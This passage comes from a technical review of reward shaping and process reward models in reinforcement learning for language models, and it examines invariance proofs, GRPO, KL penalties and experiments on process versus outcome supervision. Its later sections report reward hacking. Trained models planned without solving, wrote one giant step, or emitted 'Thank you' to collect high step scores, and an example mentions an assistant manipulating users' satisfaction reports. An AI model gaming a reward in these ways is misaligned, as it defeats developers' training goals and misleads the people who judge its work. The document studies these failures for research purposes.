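Setlur and colleagues wanted step rewards that would help a policy discover correct solutions. They argue against rewarding steps for being mathematically correct, because a model may need to write trivial or even wrong steps on the way to an answer. Instead, they measure progress under a separate policy, the prover, and reward a step if it makes the prover more likely to solve the problem.

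The prover has to be neither too weak nor too strong. One way to build a stronger prover is to let the original policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose a step raises Q from 0.1 to 0.2. With K = 4, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.344 to 0.590, so the step looks more than twice as valuable as it does with one attempt. With K = 32, the chance rises only from 0.966 to 0.999, so the step hardly seems to matter.

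Experiments with Google's Gemma models supported this. When Setlur and colleagues used progress scores to guide a search for solutions to maths problems, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter model, a prover with 9 billion parameters was more useful than one with 27 billion. The search was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to pick the best complete solution.

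Combining progress with the outcome reward in reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter model by 11% and of the 9-billion-parameter model by 15% over their starting points. Both results were more than 7% better than training on outcomes alone, and training needed five to six times fewer samples. Earlier attempts to use automatically labelled process reward models in reinforcement learning had gained only 1–2%. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, and the trained policies soon surpassed it.

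Jia and colleagues present Theorem 6 as a guarantee for this approach, but the published update differs from the one the theorem covers. Standard policy-gradient training would credit a step with its reward-to-go, which here is the final outcome minus the prover's value before the step. That value would serve only as a baseline, as in RED, so the average gradient would differ from the outcome-only gradient only in size.

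Setlur and colleagues credit each step with

Q^π(s,a) + α A^μ(s,a),

where π is the policy in training and μ is the prover. The first term is the expected outcome, and the second is the prover's assessment of this step alone. The formula follows from an objective that holds the distribution of states fixed at those the previous policy visited, so it ignores how a step changes the progress rewards available later. This is why the prover can influence what the policy explores, and also why the performance difference lemma no longer protects the optimum.

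Jia and colleagues' own example shows the risk. Suppose the trained policy already makes the better second choice on both sides. Going left then receives a credit of 1 + α × 0, and going right 2/3 + α × 1/2. Training favors going right, the worse path, whenever α is above 2/3. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Setlur and colleagues set α to 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger one.

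Their theory gives a reason to avoid provers like this one. They prove that an update improves the policy more when the prover distinguishes clearly between the policy's possible steps, and less when the prover's ratings of those steps conflict with the policy's. This result covers only a single update, so it doesn't establish where training ends up. The accuracy gains suggest that the provers in these experiments mostly favored useful steps. Reducing α to zero late in training would restore the outcome objective.

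Using the policy as its own prover avoids the disagreement, but Setlur and colleagues point out that the update is then equivalent to training on outcomes alone. More precisely, it is 1 + α times as large as the outcome-only update, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker. Their penalty coefficient was 0.001, so this would have made little practical difference.

### Rewarding good reasoning in correct answers

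Some developers try to improve reasoning without rewarding wrong answers by rewarding its quality only when the answer is right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, do this with a Thinking Reward Model, which gives one score, r_t, to the whole reasoning process instead of scoring each step. They trained it on about 103,000 pairs of solutions that both reached the right answer, using another language model to judge which was more coherent and efficient. A process reward model (PRM) for maths steps agreed with the judge on only 46.3% of held-out pairs, so step correctness is different from this kind of quality.

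The training reward is

r = r_v × [1 − α + α σ(r_t)],

where r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and σ is the logistic function. With their choice of α = 0.2, wrong answers earn 0 and correct ones earn between 0.8 and 1, depending on the reasoning.

This reward does not always preserve the set of optimal policies for r_v alone, contrary to Theorem 5.1 in the paper. Suppose two correct solutions have σ(r_t) of 0.9 and 0.5, and no other correct solution scores higher than 0.9. Under r_v, both receive 1, and any mixture of them is optimal. Under this reward, they receive 0.98 and 0.90, so an optimal policy never produces the second solution.

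The proof in the appendix uses potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to the thinking score if the final answer is correct and zero otherwise. This potential depends on the finished response, the same flaw as in the proof for Attention Based Credit. Grześ also requires the potential to return to zero at the end, and this one doesn't. The appendix shows that the shaping rewards add up to the finished response's thinking score, which varies between correct responses.

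Without a KL penalty, any policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original one, though the reverse need not hold. The lowest reward for a correct answer is higher than the reward for a wrong one, so a policy that maximises the new reward answers correctly wherever it can, which also maximises the original reward. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) has a similar goal for a different process reward, which favours states that have previously led to success. The goal is that a policy that maximises this process reward should also maximise the outcome reward.

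Zhang and colleagues train with a KL penalty, under which the optimum does change. The table shows this for the two correct solutions and one wrong answer, each with a reference probability of 1/3.

| Reward | β | Better reasoning | Worse reasoning | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| With thinking score | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.428 | 0.071 |
| Correctness only | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00002 |
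| With thinking score | 0.1 | 0.690 | 0.310 | 0.00004 |

The wrong answer becomes slightly more likely because the thinking score can only reduce the reward for a correct answer. Lowering β makes wrong answers very rare but strengthens the preference between the correct solutions.

Even one-way preservation assumes that the policy can answer every answerable question. A real model may have to trade accuracy against reasoning quality. If it answered 81% of questions correctly with nearly perfect thinking scores, its average reward would be almost 0.81, slightly more than if it answered all of them correctly with thinking scores near zero. With the lower limit of 0.8, the optimal accuracy can't fall below 80% of the best the model could achieve. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) also gives wrong answers zero, but it gives correct ones their quality score with no fixed minimum. If that score can approach zero,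 a poorly written correct solution receives hardly more reward than a wrong one.

Adding the thinking score to the correctness reward raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 44.0% to 46.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 20.4% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Better reasoning, as the judge defined it, apparently helped these models reach correct answers, so the change to the objective may well have been worthwhile.

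These gains are also evidence that the objective changed. Zhang and colleagues apply GRPO to the total reward of each complete response, so an added reward that met the constant-sum condition would cancel and have no effect. When every answer in a group is correct, the whole update comes from differences in thinking scores. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which can magnify these differences, as Lee and colleagues warned about length penalties. If half the responses in a group earn 0.98 and half earn 0.90, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had been right and half wrong.

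## Do the guarantees survive real training algorithms?

The guarantees survive only in part. The theorems describe the best possible policy, but real training stops before reaching it and relies on noisy estimates of how good each token is. A shaping term that leaves the optimum unchanged can still speed up learning, slow it down, or stop it altogether. Some common shortcuts in training code also invalidate the guarantee, so that even perfect training would end at a different policy.

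### With exact advantages, shaping does nothing

Potential-based shaping shifts the value of a state and of every action in it by the same amount, so advantages do not change. An algorithm using exact advantages would make the same updates with and without shaping throughout training. Any benefit or harm from shaping must come from errors and noise in the advantage estimates, and from how these change the actions the policy samples.

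PPO usually estimates advantages by combining observed rewards with the predictions of a value network, the critic. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead it relies on observed rewards. Suppose there is no discount and the critic still predicts zero everywhere. Shaping then changes the estimated advantage of the token chosen in state s_t by

−Φ(s_t) + (1 − λ)[Φ(s_{t+1}) + λΦ(s_{t+2}) + λ²Φ(s_{t+3}) + …].

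The first term is the same for every token the policy could choose in that state, so it has no effect on average. The rest is a weighted average of later potentials. With λ = 0.95, about two thirds of the weight falls on the next 20 tokens. Tokens that soon lead to a high potential therefore get credit before the critic has learned anything, which helps training if the potential is good and hurts it if the potential is poor. The effect fades as the critic learns to predict the shaped rewards. With λ = 1, only the first term remains, so shaping can reduce noise but cannot favour any token.

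*Beyond Imitation* (2025) makes a related argument about noise. It derives token rewards from a model trained on demonstrations and measures them relative to an earlier checkpoint of that model. If the model and the checkpoint assign similar values to each state, the total future reward varies less from token to token, which should make updates steadier.

### Shaping as a starting guess

The same is true of Q-learning, as Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values shows. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values, Q(s,a). After each step, it moves the estimate for the current state and action toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

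Suppose two learners have the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts from a table Q₀. The other receives no shaping and starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). The first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).

Grouping each potential with the value of the same state gives

r + γ max[Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)],

which is the second learner's error. The two tables therefore change by equal amounts and always differ by Φ(s). Most rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between values in the same state, so the learners also behave identically.

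Wiewiora cites earlier results on goal-reaching tasks showing that if the initial values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. With optimistic initial values and a deterministic environment, polynomial time is enough.

Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks. But PPO has a close counterpart. A critic trained with shaping that outputs V − Φ has the same errors as an unshaped critic that outputs V. A developer with a good potential could therefore add it to the critic's output and leave the reward alone, which would avoid most of the mistakes described below. GRPO has no critic, and an exactly invariant addition to the reward normally cancels out.

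### Two potentials with the same optimum

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested how much the choice of potential matters. Their agents had to cross a 9 × 9 grid between opposite corners, through a single opening in a line of wall or lava. Stepping into lava ended the attempt with no reward. The agents had no memory and saw only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells. Khabibullaev and Dandekar preregistered their main comparisons and ran PPO for three million steps, with ten runs per condition and 160 in total.

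One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both used the exact form from the theorem, with a potential of zero at the goal and in lava. A third condition gave a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance but no penalty for increasing it. The table shows the average success rate over the course of training.

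| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned the task, so giving up the guarantee did far more damage than choosing a poor potential. But shaping that kept the guarantee could still hurt learning with the wall and the small view. The straight-line potential slowed learning significantly (p = 0.002). The shortest-path potential did worse on average because three of its ten runs never learned, but this difference was not significant.

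The shortest-path potential helped with lava in both views, though the effect was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearly significant with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The unshaped agents mainly struggled to find the gap in the lava, which the shortest path goes through. In 88% of the runs where they ran out of time, they had not crossed the lava line.

Shaping also caused more attempts to end in lava early in training. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of attempts ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. This happens because the potential must be zero when an attempt ends. These potentials are negative elsewhere, so a step into lava raises the potential to zero and earns an immediate reward. Halfway to the goal, that reward is about 0.5 for the straight-line potential, while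 the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. The discounted shaping total is the same for dying as for reaching the goal, so lava is never optimal, but an untrained critic's value estimates don't yet reflect this.

Something similar could happen in text. With a negative potential, such as the length predictor described earlier, an end-of-sequence token earns an immediate reward wherever it appears. Until the critic learns to predict this reward, training could favour ending responses too soon.

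The experiments used only two small grids and one set of PPO settings, and a language model observes its whole state and cannot return to an earlier one, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about text. The results do refute the assumption that shaping with a valid guarantee never does harm.

### Mismatched discounts

Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping term in a way that shows what remains when its discount differs from the algorithm's:

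γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

If the shaping term uses a discount but the algorithm adds up rewards without one, the differences Φ(s′) − Φ(s) cancel along the response, but (γ − 1)Φ(s′) remains at every step. If the algorithm discounts and the shaping term does not, (1 − γ)Φ(s′) remains instead. When potentials are positive, the first mismatch penalises time spent in high-potential states and the second rewards it.

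Even a discount very close to 1 can matter in long responses. Suppose the potential stays near 0.5 and a discount of 0.999 applies only to the shaping term. Shaping then lowers the reward by about 0.0005 per token, or about 0.25 over a 500-token response. At β = 0.1, this reduces the response's odds relative to a very short one by a factor of about 12. Wang and colleagues do not enforce the discount correction in their generated rewards for grid puzzles, and they rightly do not claim invariance for them.

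Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that this leftover also explained the shortest-path runs that never learned. The discounts in those runs matched, so shaping left the optimum unchanged, but the undiscounted rewards still favoured lingering. In the failed runs, an attempt that ran out of time collected 2.51–2.77 in total, compared with 2.11–2.14 for one that reached the goal. To test this explanation, they raised every potential except the final one by 1, which turned the bonus for lingering into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, so something else must be at least part of the cause. They suggest that the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from such a small view, or that the program's rescaling of rewards may interfere.

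### Responses cut off at a length limit

When a response is cut off, its last potential stays in the total reward unless the program resets it to zero. In the grid experiments, attempts ended after 324 steps, and a discount of 0.99 shrank this extra reward to about 4% of the potential. Preference training usually has no discount, so the full potential remains. Suppose the potential is the predicted chance of a correct answer, and a rambling response hits the token limit with a potential of 0.7. That response gets 0.7 more shaping reward than a finished wrong answer, which multiplies the odds of rambling over answering wrongly by about 4 at β = 0.5 and about 1,100 at β = 0.1.

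Resetting the potential to zero is correct if the program scores a cut-off response as though it were finished. Some programs instead add the critic's prediction of the rewards that would have followed. With shaping, this prediction is V − Φ, which already subtracts the leftover potential, so a reset would subtract it a second time.

### Potentials that change during training

Developers often learn the potential while the policy trains. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this can be safe. In Bahrpeyma's restatement, the shaping reward has to be

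γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s),

where Φ_k is the version of the potential in use when the agent leaves s, and Φ_{k+1} is the version in use when it arrives at s′. The next step then subtracts exactly the number that this one added, so the intermediate potentials still cancel. The final potential must again be fixed, or the potentials bounded in a discounted task that never ends.

Code that computes both potentials with the latest version of the network breaks this rule. Suppose generation and training run in parallel, and an update to the network halfway through a response lowers the potential at that point from 0.5 to 0.3. The first half has already added 0.5, but the second half subtracts only 0.3, so 0.2 stays in the total. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the response's odds by 7.4. Scoring each finished response with a single version of the network avoids the error.

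Even a valid moving potential may not improve learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that Adamczyk and colleagues found in 2025 that using an agent's own value estimates as the potential improved learning in some environments and worsened it in others.

### MeRLa against its own claim

In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) proposes MeRLa, a learned addition to the reward, and claims that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A small network reads representations of the prompt and the finished response and outputs one number, which MeRLa multiplies by 0.3 and adds to the reward model's score. The network learns from 64 auxiliary tasks and stays frozen during reinforcement learning, so the problem of a potential that changes during training does not arise.

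The issue is the total. Chu writes the network's output as a sum of terms γφ(x, y_{≤t}) − φ(x, y_{<t}), where φ is a potential for the text so far. For a response of T tokens, these add up to

γφ(x,y) − φ(x) − (1 − γ)[φ(x, y_{≤1}) + … + φ(x, y_{≤T−1})].

This includes the potential of the finished response, which MeRLa never resets, and the leftover from an unmatched discount. The proof reduces the total to a function of the first and last states, then treats it as independent of the policy, even though the last state is the response, which the policy chooses.

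MeRLa's training includes a penalty for departing from this form, and Chu cites the penalty's low final value, 0.0034, as evidence of near-invariance. Without a discount, however, every reward for text fits this form exactly. Another part of the training makes the combined reward rank preferred responses above rejected ones. Adding the same amount to every response to a prompt could not affect that ranking, so this part pushes the network away from invariance.

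With GRPO on Llama-3-8B, MeRLa raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on a maths test from 44.5% to 53.4%. As with the thinking score, these gains are evidence that the objective changed. The KL coefficient was only 0.004, so a difference of 0.1 between the network's outputs for two responses changes their odds by a factor of about 1,800 at the KL-regularised optimum.

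Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only when the penalty is zero, but it would not hold even then. Chu also argues that a policy-preserving addition cannot lower expected performance, but the grid experiments contradict this. MeRLa is better understood as a second reward model. It may well be a good one, but developers should evaluate it as a change to what training optimizes.

### Crediting a token only with its own reward

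A potential that passes every test so far can still change the result of training if the algorithm credits each token with its own shaping reward and ignores later ones. Setlur and colleagues' method credits progress rewards this way.

In the three-response example, the valid potential from the earlier table gives the first tokens of A, B and C shaping rewards of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, which later shaping rewards cancel. If the algorithm credits each token with the final score plus only that token's shaping reward, the first tokens receive 1.4, 1.1 and 0, and no later choice can correct for this. With β = 0.5, training settles at probabilities of 0.621, 0.341 and 0.038, whereas the true optimum is 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075.

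Many programs treat the KL penalty this way. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) compare two gradients for it. Let ρ_n be log(π/π_ref) at token n. The gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses is the average of

Σ_n (ρ_n + ρ_{n+1} + … + ρ_L) ∇ log π(y_n),

where L is the last token. The token-level version, which GRPO made popular, is the average of

Σ_n ρ_n ∇ log π(y_n).

The sequence-level gradient holds each token responsible for later departures from the reference policy that it leads to. The token-level gradient does not.

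In the Canberra example, the optimal policy strongly favours "Canberra" after "Certainly", which incurs an expected KL penalty of 0.164 at the city token. After "Possibly", the expected penalty is only 0.037. The sequence-level gradient includes these later penalties in the update for the first word, and training settles on "Certainly" 64% of the time. The token-level gradient leaves them out, and the share rises to 69%. The expected reward rises from 0.733 to 0.756, but the full objective, which includes the KL penalty, falls slightly from 0.597 to 0.594.

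Zhang and Ba recommend the token-level gradient for long reasoning with reliable rewards, even though they know that the sequence-level gradient is the correct one for the stated objective. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. Averaged over seven tests, accuracy was 31.2% with GRPO and 34.8% when they also made the reference policy a moving average of the trained policy. WARP, which combines a moving reference with the sequence-level penalty, reached 10.6%. Noise is a plausible reason for the gap, since the sequence-level gradient adds up log-ratios over the rest of the response, but other parts of WARP may also have contributed. A moving reference also means there is no fixed KL-regularised optimum to preserve.

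### Penalties whose gradient is wrong

Even for one token, the usual estimates of the KL penalty can mislead. Programs often use only the sampled token to estimate the divergence, then differentiate that estimate. Zhang and Ba list the average gradient this produces when the current policy generates the responses. Here w is π_ref/π for the sampled token.

| Estimate in the loss | Value | Gradient |
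|---|---|---|
| K1: −log w | Correct | Zero |
| K2: (log w)²/2 | Wrong | Correct |
| K3: −log w + w − 1 | Correct | That of KL(π_ref ‖ π) |

With K1, the monitored KL value is accurate, but the penalty has no average effect on the policy. GRPO uses K3, which penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction. In the three-response example, this moves the optimal probabilities to 0.543, 0.329 and 0.128, making C, which scores zero, 1.7 times as likely.

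K1 and K3 go wrong because differentiating the estimate ignores how the policy's changes affect which tokens it samples. Zhang and Ba correct this by multiplying the estimate by π divided by a frozen copy of itself. The ratio equals 1, so the value stays the same, but its gradient supplies the missing part. (For K1, they also freeze the estimate.)

The correct direction performed worse in their experiments. When they calculated the divergence mainly from the 32 most likely tokens, penalising KL(π_ref ‖ π) averaged 42.3% accuracy, against 36.4% for the standard direction. Adding an entropy-like term to the standard version closed the gap. These accuracy scores show that a different penalty can be more useful, but they don't measure how well training optimised the original objective.

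### Normalising rewards within a group

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves, for agents that learn together, that such normalisation cancels any common shift or positive rescaling of the returns. For text, this means that doubling every response's total reward has no effect in GRPO, although it normally acts like halving β.

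The division also means that β no longer sets a fixed trade-off between the reward and the KL penalty. For a given prompt, dividing rewards by σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. If rewards are 1 or 0, σ is 0.5 when half the answers are right and about 0.1 when 99% are. The KL penalty is therefore about five times weaker, relative to the reward, on the easier prompt. Its relative strength also changes as the policy improves.

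Normalising process rewards separately at each turn does more damage, because it can undo the cancellation that shaping depends on. Suppose two responses have three turns each, with shaping rewards of 0.1, 0.8 and −0.9 in the first and zero throughout in the second, so both total zero. Normalising each turn across the pair gives the first response +1, +1 and −1, and the second −1, −1 and +1. The totals are now +1 and −1, because the −0.9 counts no more than the 0.1. Adding these numbers to an outcome advantage favours the first response for a reason unrelated to the original objective.

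In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) normalise a process reward separately from the outcome reward. They train models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. They make the model give a short answer just before and just after the code runs, and score each answer 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The process reward is the second score minus the first. This is a difference of potentials, so they cite the classic theorem to support it. But they call their case "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because they use group normalisation and because a forced answer only approximates a state's value.

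Another reason for caution is that the potential does not return to zero at the end, so a response that is wrong before the crop and right after it earns a process reward of 2, while one that is right both times earns 0. If all the responses in a group end correctly and follow the required format, the outcome advantages are zero and only the process reward remains. If half of those responses earned 2 and half earned 0, training discourages the ones that were already right before the crop. Measuring the accuracy of first answers during training would show whether models learn to withhold correct answers until after the crop.

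TACO gives the process reward a small weight of 0.15. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best similar system. Replacing the difference between the two scores with their sum lowered the average on five benchmarks from 72.0% to 67.5%. With the sum, models could get more reward by writing the answer early, and their accuracy rose quickly during training but ended below that of plain GRPO.

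### GRPO's implicit process rewards

In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that GRPO's updates are the same as those of a method with step rewards, although GRPO appears to give every token in a response the same credit. When several responses in a group begin with the same tokens, their updates to those tokens add up to what they would be if GRPO had credited the shared opening in each response with the average reward of those responses. This average estimates the opening's value from samples, as many process reward models do. The proof assumes that the loss weights all tokens in the group equally and that each batch is used for only one update.

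Sullivan and Koller checked for shared openings while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths. With six responses per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared opening. A single shared token counts as a shared opening, so this figure alone shows little about how much credit the openings carry. However, the shared portion grew as training converged.

The equivalence describes ordinary outcome training in different terms, so it cannot change the optimum, but it does show how learning can go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, six responses have an average score of 0.42. Three of them share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33. Because this is below the group average, GRPO makes the opening less likely, even though it leads to the best response in the group. The reduction counts three times because three responses share the opening.

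Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share the opening up to that token. They tested it with GPT-2 on a tree of four left-or-right choices. One path earned 1, other paths with the same opening earned a negative reward, and the rest earned 0.7. In the most extreme case, GRPO never produced the best path in the last 50 of 250 steps, although it had done so early in training, while λ-GRPO produced it 75% of the time. The test added no token-level reward, so training can miss the optimum even when the objective is unchanged.

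I think the triple counting is consistent with the objective, though. Expected reward is an average over responses, so an opening that half of them share should get half the weight. λ-GRPO divides by the number of copies, which gives rare continuations as much weight as common ones, so its update no longer estimates the gradient of expected reward. It gives up some accuracy in the gradient for better exploration.

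On five maths benchmarks, λ-GRPO raised the Qwen model's average from 48.4% to 55.8% without a KL penalty, and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rose from 8.4% to 10.0% without the penalty and fell from 10.0% to 9.7% with it. Some of these benchmarks are small, with margins of error of several points. In all four settings, λ-GRPO reached a higher peak accuracy on held-out problems, and it took less than half as many steps on average.

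## What have experiments on process and outcome supervision found?

Step-by-step feedback has worked well for choosing among finished solutions and for teaching models to reach right answers by sound reasoning. It has worked less well as a reward in reinforcement learning, where models have learned to collect high step scores without finishing the task. The more successful runs capped the step rewards, phased them out or combined them with a check of the final answer.

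### Right answers with wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome supervision, the model wrote many solutions to each problem and learned from those with the right final answer. For process supervision, it learned from the worked solutions people had written for the dataset. At test time, the trained model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

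The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also measured trace error, which is how often a solution with a right final answer contained at least one wrong step. To measure trace error, human raters checked the steps behind 200 right answers from each model.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
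| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of supervision led to similar rates of wrong answers, but the model trained on final answers more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. In one case it correctly answered that someone who uses 6 face masks a day needs 12 for two days, but its reason for multiplying was that "there are 2 days in a day". Supervising final answers also took much less human input, at 1–4 tokens per question instead of hundreds.

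The trace error rates are rough estimates because the raters often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both raters saw would lower the 19.8% in the first row to 7.9%, and counting every error that either rater saw would raise it to 31.7%.

Outcome supervision led to lower trace error when it was applied through a reward model. After each step, the outcome reward model predicted whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. Trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the outcome-trained model learned from the solutions this reward model ranked highest, instead of from all those with right answers.

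They also trained a policy with a process reward model (PRM), itself trained on human labels for the steps of 1,560 solutions. At each step, the policy wrote 96 candidates and continued from the one the PRM scored highest. It then learned to imitate the finished solutions. This procedure never adds up step scores, so a solution can't gain by having more steps. When the policy wrote one solution per problem, always choosing the most likely token, this training reduced its error rate from 41.1% to 34.4%. Training with the outcome reward model instead reduced it to 31.2%, so the human step labels gave no advantage here.

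Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be unusually well suited to outcome supervision, because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant might manipulate its users into reporting more satisfaction.

### Choosing a solution is easier than training on step scores

The best-known result in favour of process supervision comes from using a PRM to choose among finished solutions, not from training a policy on step rewards. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a PRM on 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions. A fixed model based on GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem in MATH-500, and the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On recent science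 and maths exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large PRM in place of human labelers to train smaller reward models on identical solutions, varying only the type of supervision. Process supervision outperformed outcome supervision at every dataset size. The process labels stopped at the first mistake, so the only extra information they gave about a wrong solution was where it first went wrong.

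Reinforcement learning is a harder test for a reward model than choosing among samples. When a fixed model writes the solutions, a flaw in the PRM matters only if it gives one of them too high a score. Training shifts the policy toward whatever raises the score, so it can make such solutions common.

A scoring rule that is harmless for choosing among solutions can still be harmful as a training reward. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. If every step has a probability of 0.99, a 10-step solution scores 0.904 and a 50-step solution scores 0.605. Choosing by this score could favor a shorter solution, but a policy trained on it could learn to omit or merge steps.

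### Two ways to limit step rewards

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that training with learned rewards could leave a model worse than training with a reward only for correct answers. Adding an outcome reward model made little difference, probably because checking the final answer already supplied the same information. Adding a process reward model (PRM) changed the length of solutions and the number of steps, but the model wrote unnecessary steps that did not improve its accuracy.

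The paper proposes two changes to the step rewards. One of them, clipping, replaces a step's score r_k with min(r_k, η) − η, where η is a threshold. A step that scores at or above the threshold gets zero reward, and a step that scores below it gets a negative reward. Extra steps therefore can't raise the total but can lower it, so clipping can favour short solutions.

The second change, called Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the step before the last keeps its full score and the last gets zero. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. The total equals the first step's score, here 0.9, however many steps follow. This limits what the policy can gain from the PRM, but it doesn't meet the constant-sum condition, because solutions with different first steps have different totals.

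Delta also relies on the bias that arises when a reward depends on later text. Choosing a better third step raises that step's reward but lowers the second step's reward by the same amount. The total doesn't change, so an exact gradient would give the third step no credit for its score. But the reward-to-go leaves out the drop in the second step's reward, so the third step gets credit for its full score. In effect, training rewards every step for its own score, although the total depends only on the first step's score.

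DeepSeek's researchers decided against PRMs for DeepSeek-R1, their 2025 reasoning model, and listed them among their unsuccessful attempts. They gave three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Whether a step is correct is also hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A learned PRM also leads to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward, and retraining the PRM in response complicates training. They accepted that PRMs were good at ranking finished responses, but did not think the benefit in training justified the extra computation.

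### How summed scores reward planning without solving

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of this reward hacking on adding up step scores. They trained a PRM on Lightman's labels and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. The table shows one of their training examples. The first three steps set out what to do, and the other six attempt the solution but contain mistakes. Credit is the reward-to-go, before subtracting a baseline.

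| Step | PRM score | Credit with summed scores | Credit with the minimum method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the step scores makes planning steps more likely and solution steps less likely. Stopping the response after its fourth step would have raised the total score from 2.54 to 3.61. Models trained on summed scores learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at training step 25, even when a tenth of the problems also carried a reward for the right answer. By training step 80, the average score on five maths benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training.

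Cheng and colleagues describe two more kinds of reward hacking, with other causes. In one, the model wrote its whole answer as a single, very long step. This happened when they subtracted the average step score of the other responses from each step's score. A baseline should not depend on what the policy does next, but this one grew with the number of remaining steps, so it acted as a fixed penalty per step.

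In the other, the model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these outputs high scores even though nothing followed them.

### Why the minimum is a new objective

To prevent the first kind of hacking, Cheng and colleagues replace the sum of the scores with the minimum, so a response earns the score of its worst step, min(r₁, …, r_n). Researchers often rank finished solutions this way, so the change makes training match how they already use PRMs at test time. Steps up to and including the worst one receive its score as credit, and later steps receive zero. In practice, the method uses a smooth version of this rule, which gives most of the weight to the lowest scores.

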